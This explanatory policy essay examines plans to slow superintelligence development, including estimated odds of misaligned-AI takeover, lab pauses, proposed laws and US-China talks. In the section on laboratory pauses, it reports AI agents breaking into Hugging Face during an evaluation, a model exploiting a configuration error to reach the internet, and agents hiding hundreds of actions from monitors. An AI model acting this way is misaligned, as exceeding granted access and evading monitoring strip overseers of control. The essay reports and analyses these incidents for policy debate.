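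Some of the scenario's other choices distribute power less evenly. The United States gets 35% of the world's compute and robots, China 20% and everyone else 45%. Alexander expects a tie to attract China, but China's share would be only 57% as large as America's. Some commentators doubt that China would ever agree to be permanently second, or that America would sign an agreement without that condition. Americans' dividend rises from $45,000 in 2032 to about $1 million in 2035, while the average payment to people elsewhere rises from $1,200 to $9,000. The group calls this a concession to political reality and doesn't think it's fair.

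### Plans B, C and D

In the scenario, the new president has other options in 2029. Under Plan B, the United States sabotages Chinese AI and uses some of its longer lead for safety work. Under Plan C, the leading American laboratory gives up part of its existing lead for safety work, and a variant called C+ adds domestic regulation. Under Plan D, companies keep racing, and superintelligence arrives about a year after AI can automate coding. In the stories for Plans B, C and D, America and China fail to agree because America won't let Chinese inspectors verify its compliance. Under Plan S, governments shut nearly everything down.

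Eli Lifland estimated how each plan would turn out if someone attempted it starting in early 2029, and five members of the group gave odds that it would happen. The table shows the figures Hamamoto reports.

| Plan | Time from automated coding to AI that could take over | Chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI | Chance of a great future | Odds that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown | About 6 years | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
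| B: sabotage of China | 2–3 years | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+: regulation at home | About 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C: use of the lead | About 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D: race | About 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

Lifland says he is far from confident in the exact outcome estimates. In the 80,000 Hours interview, the range for Plan A "or something like it" was 5–20%, perhaps because that description covers more agreements. All five members thought Plan D was the most likely path.

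If a great future requires avoiding a takeover, dividing the estimated chance of a great future by the estimated chance of avoiding a takeover gives the chance of a great future once people have avoided one. That chance is 58% for Plan A and 40% for Plan D. So most of Plan A's estimated advantage comes from keeping control of AI rather than from what people do with that control. Even under Plan A, there is about a 30% chance that people keep control but don't get a great future.

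The group disagrees about how bad the alternatives are. Members' estimates of the chance of avoiding a takeover under Plan D range from 10% (Kokotajlo) to 55% (Ryan Greenblatt). These estimates matter for Davidson's objection, because anyone near the upper end has much more to lose from a failed deal. The comparison with Plan B depends less on them, because sabotage also creates a serious risk of war, which might begin before anybody had superintelligence.

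### Would the economy grow so quickly?

James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, whom Hamamoto cites, thinks 50% growth in one year is science fantasy. Even 50% over five years, or about 8.4% a year, would be extraordinary for a country as rich as America. He also doubts that people would accept so much unemployment. In the October version, the share of Americans with jobs falls from 52% in 2033 to 17% in 2038, while in the 80,000 Hours interview, only 8% are working by 2036–37.

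The dividend would require a much larger economy. Paying $1 million a year to each of roughly 270 million American adults would cost $270 trillion a year, about nine times the country's output in 2025. That is more plausible than it sounds if robots can build other robots, but factories would still need land, minerals, power lines and permission. The group warns that the figures come from its own model and are uncertain. It adds that goods would become much cheaper and land more expensive.

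Slower growth wouldn't undermine the case for inspecting data centres or pausing at the level of top experts. It would also mean fewer new chips, and so less compute to destroy if the deal failed. But it would remove much of the plan's political appeal. The group expects a slowdown to last longer than a shutdown partly because people would be getting rich in the meantime. If the dividend were small and jobs disappeared anyway, voters might demand an end to the deal or to AI.

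### Restraining research or restraining chips

One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement thought the plan restrained research far too little. Like Scher and colleagues, the reader feared an algorithm efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware. They wanted governments to restrict the publication and teaching of advanced methods, and to share them only with researchers with security clearance. American and Chinese officials would work permanently in each other's laboratories.

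Others replied that Plan A does try to slow progress in algorithms, and that most such progress depends on large amounts of compute. Secrecy would make it harder for outsiders to judge whether an AI was safe, and if both governments knew of an extremely efficient algorithm, each could still run it without the other finding out. The reader accepted that secrecy would only delay the problem. But publication would give the algorithm to everyone instead of two governments, so the objection remains serious if such an algorithm exists, and Plan A relies on it being very hard to find.

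A contributor to the scenario suggested a variant called Plan A*, which would severely restrict the supply of chips. Research on algorithms would continue, but more slowly because researchers would have less compute. The contributor thought this might delay superintelligence by 15–30 years, and another participant ranked it among about five plans that could compete with Plan A.

The two plans fail in different ways. Suppose legal developers' effective compute eventually grows a hundredfold under each plan. Under Plan A, they have 50 times as many chips and methods twice as good, while under Plan A* they have no more chips than at the start but methods 100 times as good.

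| | Plan A | Plan A* |
|---|---|---|
| Effective compute of legal developers | 100 times as much | 100 times as much |
| Effective compute of a covert project with a fixed stock of chips | 2 times as much | 100 times as much |
| Effective compute if the deal fails and everybody destroys the new chips | 2 times as much | 100 times as much, since there are no new chips |
| Effective compute if the deal fails and nobody destroys them | 100 times as much | 100 times as much |

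Plan A is better at keeping covert projects weak, and it can be largely reversed if destroying the data centres in Canada works. Plan A* doesn't require that destruction, and it should have the advantage of taking much longer to reach the hundredfold gain. But nobody could undo its progress, and any improvements legal researchers published would also help the hidden projects.

The length of the delay depends on how far the restrictions go. If a hundredfold improvement in methods were enough for superintelligence, a delay of 15–30 years would require slowing the improvement to 17–36% a year, from a recent rate of at least threefold a year. By Cotra's square-root rule, with labour unchanged, that would mean cutting researchers' compute to between a thirteenth and a fiftieth of its present level. Governments would have to take away most of the chips that researchers already use, as well as stop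 the production of new ones. They would also have to keep AI systems, which get better as methods improve, from supplying extra labour.

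## Who can steer development today, and what have they done?

In Plan A, a new American president ends the race to superintelligence in 2029. The current president, Donald Trump, said in November 2026 that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. His administration calls AI "SI", for "super intelligence". A few companies also steer development by deciding when to train and release the most capable models, and a few others make the chips. Governments can restrict both. Researchers can refuse to work on a model, and voters can elect new legislators or keep data centres out of their towns.

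### Laboratories that paused

A laboratory can stop its own training without a law or a treaty, but it can't stop its rivals. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for handling dangerous models. It dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it had no significant lead over its competitors. Companies are most tempted to cut corners on safety when the race is close.

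In June Anthropic said the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" development, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that the company had reportedly filed for a stock market listing days earlier.

OpenAI has paused training twice after security incidents. In July, some of its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation, and in August OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks. In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. It then had teams of agents try to escape from their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's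 *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The Wall Street Journal reported in late September that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

OpenAI's pause in frontier AI training lasted only eleven days because the company just needed to repair particular faults, which is much easier than showing that superintelligence would be safe. Outsiders couldn't fully check the repairs. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

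### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

In his 12 September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for a slowdown. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, that democratic governments and industry govern the pace of AI together, and that America coordinate with China on safety while keeping its limits on chip exports. Anthropic and OpenAI each promised to admit the evaluators regardless of what their rivals did. Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that both companies have only partly kept this promise, because full access would expose their trade secrets. Still, METR's study of Anthropic changed many forecasters' minds despite its redactions, so even limited access can be useful.

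On 30 November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the stage in which a model learns to predict human data, by at least six weeks, from November to January, to first improve alignment and protection against theft. Smaller research runs continued. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that the company had moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to work such as safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others.

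The six-week delay is small compared with the overall rate of progress. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, it grows by about 30% in six weeks. If METR is right that Anthropic's models have been improving 1.9 times as fast as before, the other 46 weeks of a year would bring as much progress as 87 weeks used to, even if all work stopped during the delay. The delay is much larger relative to the company's lead. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that American companies are rarely more than 6–12 months ahead of Chinese models, and six weeks is between 12% and 23% of that.

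Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see training begin. Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of more than a month in October, before its shares began trading. The critic accepts that the company did postpone something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but notes that Anthropic kept releasing products. Anthropic decides for itself when its security is good enough to resume.

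Amodei still calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states might build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that people can build it safely. Only the first of these reasons depends on what other countries do, so Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support a pause that everyone joined. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, disagrees more sharply. He thinks that making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than America's lead over China. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, try hard to negotiate an international deal, and resume slowly only if China seemed determined to race regardless.

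### A waiting period for new models

Anthropic now waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research into making later models more capable. Amodei wants American law to require a wait of about 60–90 days for significantly more powerful models, and to let a regulator extend that wait. Both the policy and the proposal exempt safety work.

Such a wait matters more as AI research speeds up. If it takes 120 days to train a model and use it to develop the next one, a 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by 12% and a 90-day wait by 75%. If AI later cut the work to 30 days, developers could complete 12 cycles a year without a rule, about 8 with the 14-day wait, and only 3 with the 90-day wait. A 90-day wait would allow at most about four cycles a year, however fast the models became. This is a direct way to restrain an intelligence explosion, but researchers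 could keep using the previous model while they waited, and a company might improve its models in steps too small to count as significant.

### OpenAI's limit on capability

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published a few hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, proposed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each threshold, and the first test would be whether people could still monitor what a model was doing. Altman expects the limits to rise as people become more confident in safety measures and as human abilities grow, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

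If the limit were close to human ability, it would prevent superintelligence as Bostrom defines it. A looser limit would allow superintelligence but restrict how far it could exceed people. Altman and Brockman argue that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding. This is an argument for a limit even if researchers solve alignment.

To set the thresholds, OpenAI would combine other tests with perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Text reaches a model in pieces called tokens. If the model gives the i-th of N correct tokens a probability of pᵢ, then

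perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and better models score lower. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories calculate perplexity differently. If one company splits a text into 1,000 tokens and its model scores 10, another company's model that predicts the whole text equally well but splits it into 800 tokens scores 10^(1,000/800), or about 17.8. A common standard could correct for this, but it is harder to infer how dangerous a model is from how well it predicts text, especially now that developers get many of their improvements by training models to act. UA.News says the proposal doesn't explain what governments would do or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

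### Staff and campaigners

More than 1,100 AI workers signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a July open letter asking the United States to develop tools for pacing AI. Amodei and several other Anthropic founders signed it, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. The letter asked for the ability to slow down later but didn't commit anyone to slow down now. The AI Daily Brief (2026) notes that, days earlier, nearly every major technology company had signed a letter asking the Trump administration to protect open-source AI. Once a model is released for anyone to download, nobody can withdraw it, so more open releases would make pacing harder.

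Employees could jointly refuse to work, as well as sign letters. Scher and colleagues think perhaps a few hundred people are essential to the leading companies, so a refusal by even some of them would probably slow development. A single resignation does much less because the company can hire someone else, as Anthropic could when the researcher Jacob Coxon left in September, accusing it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives.

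Lord Hunt, a former British minister, wrote *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* as officials gathered for the AI summit in New Delhi in February. He wants Britain to lead negotiations for a moratorium, as it helped lead those for treaties on nuclear weapons, chemical weapons and landmines. Britain could regulate Google DeepMind's work in London, but it has no such power over Anthropic or OpenAI in California. Andrea Miotti, the head of the campaign group ControlAI, wrote in Persuasion that by June more than 150 lawmakers in Britain and Canada had called for binding limits on superintelligence, up to a ban.

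In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders responded to Amodei's September essay by asking for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. Hindustan Times' *'Hit brakes, ban superintelligence'* reports that he wanted Trump and President Xi Jinping of China to negotiate a treaty. Their summit that month produced no such treaty. Head Topics' *Manifestations Stop The AI Race* reports that in November about 100 people made the same demand outside OpenAI's headquarters, and others protested in about twenty cities. The two presidents' next meeting didn't produce a treaty either.

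Sanders also introduced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026) reports that the bill would pause systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations until a federal review process was running, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison. The threshold is ten times MIRI's cap and a hundredth of Aguirre's. The bill is still in committee and will lapse when the current Congress ends in January, so somebody would have to introduce it again.

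### What governments did

The American government has shown that it can stop a model quickly. In June, according to Persuasion, it used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5, and Anthropic had to disable both that model and the more powerful Mythos. But by November Anthropic was releasing newer versions of both.

Trump prefers voluntary agreements on safety. On 29 September he and the leaders of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, outside auditors and independent oversight committees. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that at a meeting on 3 December they agreed to hire the auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. None of these commitments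 requires the companies to slow development. The law firm Arnold & Porter points out in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that voluntary commitments can still shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that didn't sign. An injured customer might therefore be able to use the accord in court.

On 29 September, the day he signed the accord, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". For now, the two terms have the same legal meaning, so an American official who negotiates about super intelligence may be discussing ordinary chatbots.

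The European Union has stronger legal powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate a model, restrict or end its availability on the European market, and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the same figure as in Sanders's bill. Few developers would want to lose European customers, but a developer that kept a model out of Europe could continue training it elsewhere.

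Nvidia, TSMC and ASML could slow every laboratory at once by refusing to supply chips or chip-making machines. But they profit from AI's growth and have little reason to slow it, so in practice the use of this power depends on governments. In November the United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent abroad. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Nvidia's second-tier H200 remains the best chip China is allowed to buy, though China has ordered few. These controls affect who leads more than how fast the leader moves, and they give China another reason to develop its own chips.

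### Talks between the United States and China

*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi's September summit ended without a formal agreement on AI, but that the two countries planned a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that they also expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). Either step would help with a treaty, since officials who have never compared tests could hardly agree on a threshold.

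When the presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi asked for cooperation to prevent safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Such an agreement would limit the form AI takes, but VOA did not find it in any of the written statements from the talks, and in Geneva that same month the United States opposed binding rules on autonomous weapons.

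The table sorts the main actions by what they changed. A procedural change affects how companies or governments monitor or discuss AI, but doesn't require them to build it differently or more slowly.

| Act in 2026 | What it changed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its pledge to pause | Procedure | A voluntary delay in November, but no new pledge to pause |
| United States bars foreigners from Fable 5 | Pace of release | Reversed, with newer versions out by November |
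| OpenAI pauses training in August and September | Pace | Training resumed after two weeks and after 11 days |
| Anthropic delays pretraining | Pace | Due to end in January, unless Anthropic extends it |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Pace, slightly | In force, at Anthropic's discretion |
| White House accord | Procedure | Deadlines in December and January |
| American chip controls | Pace in China | Tightened in November |
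| Channel and dialogue with China | Procedure | Talks continue |
| Agreement on military decisions | Form, if kept | No written text |
| OpenAI's limits on capability | Nothing yet | A proposal |
| Sanders's bill | Nothing yet | In committee |

Nobody has yet imposed a lasting limit on the pace of the leading laboratories. But the pauses show that companies can stop expensive training at short notice, which would make a binding rule easier to carry out.

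### Collingridge's dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but don't yet know what harm it will do. Once they know, industries and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. For example, oil companies began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s. Some doctors warned against it at the time, but convincing evidence that ordinary exposure harmed children took decades to gather. By then refineries and engines depended on lead, and the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars didn't stop until 2021.

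Today's AI agents are already expensive to change. People have seen them break into other organisations' computers, but companies have built products and working methods around them, and investors expect a return. Anthropic alone raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November, according to UA.News. Superintelligence is at an earlier stage, since nobody has built it or observed its effects. But its developers will probably use much of the same money, chips and agents, so it is becoming harder to steer before anyone knows what it will do.

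Collingridge favoured technologies that people can easily correct if they have misjudged them. His advice is a good reason to prefer models that their owners can switch off, and to avoid making hospitals or armies dependent on a system nobody can replace. However, it assumes that people survive their mistakes and remain able to act. If the first serious mistake with superintelligence could be irreversible, people have to make some decisions before the evidence is complete.

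Politics is also slow compared with AI progress. Amodei notes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years AI went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Better methods would make a fixed limit on compute less effective even while Congress was debating it, so a bill that lets a regulator lower the limit would stay effective for longer.

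### What the public wants

Most Americans seem to favour caution. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, reports that 67% think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly, and that four in five want the government to keep safety rules even if the rules slow development.

The second result matches a Gallup survey of about 3,100 American adults in spring 2025. Gallup asked whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Eighty per cent chose the rules and 9% chose speed. But the question didn't mention superintelligence, a ban or any specific drawback of slower development, and some people may have chosen the rules mainly to protect their data.

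The Future of Life Institute asked 2,000 American adults about superhuman AI in autumn 2025. The 64% who opposed it included both people who wanted to wait until it was proven safe and people who never wanted it, and these two groups might disagree completely about a permanent ban. The institute campaigns for a prohibition, so a survey by a neutral pollster would be more persuasive.

Voters have already limited some of the data centres that AI needs. According to Landes, local ballots in the November elections included roughly 45 measures on data centres, and voters passed about 33 restrictive ones. Their main concerns were electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure, so these votes are weak evidence of support for a ban. Companies may also build elsewhere.

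The same elections gave the Democrats at least 250 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate. Wiblin thinks AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth most important cause of the backlash. If every Democrat supported an AI bill, it would need only four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that overcome a filibuster. To override a veto from Trump, it would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republicans in the House. Wiblin expects that smaller measures, such as whistleblower protections and better security against theft, are more likely to pass. These would mostly change procedures, though a law that stopped companies from training more powerful models until they had secured their existing ones could also slow development.

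### Who may choose for everyone?

The companies say that the decision isn't theirs alone. In June OpenAI argued that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules, and Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026) reports Altman and Brockman's view that laboratories shouldn't decide by themselves how far AI may exceed people. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November that people shouldn't accept a "handover" of society to AI. His objection also applies to Plan A, which ends with such a handover. But both companies keep building more capable models while society decides, and if nobody else acts, the developers will settle the matter by carrying out their own plans.

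Some critics distrust AI companies even when the companies ask for regulation. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, has accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", in which a company shapes the rules to hinder its competitors. In October, a leaked draft of a bill that Anthropic was promoting added to the suspicion. The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that capture usually happens slowly and out of public view, whereas people are debating AI openly and are already wary of the industry. A rule can also benefit both Anthropic and the public, so it is better to judge each rule by its likely effects.

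Leaving the choice to each developer has a further problem, which philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. Suppose a superintelligence would be unsafe, and each of five developers independently has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it safe. If any of them may go ahead alone, there is a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) that at least one will. Requiring all five to agree nearly removes that danger. But if the superintelligence would be safe and each developer has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting, there is a 41% chance that at least one will block it. With a majority vote, the chance of either mistake is below 1%. Real developers share data and incentives, so their errors would be less independent, but the example still favours a majority vote over letting any developer proceed alone or giving each one a veto.

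Who should vote on superintelligence remains unsettled. Trump won an election and can claim a mandate to refuse global rules, while the new Congress can claim a more recent one. But Americans are only about 4% of the world's population, and everyone else would bear the risks of an American superintelligence and might lose its benefits under an American ban. Even a treaty between the United States and China would leave out nearly four-fifths of humanity.
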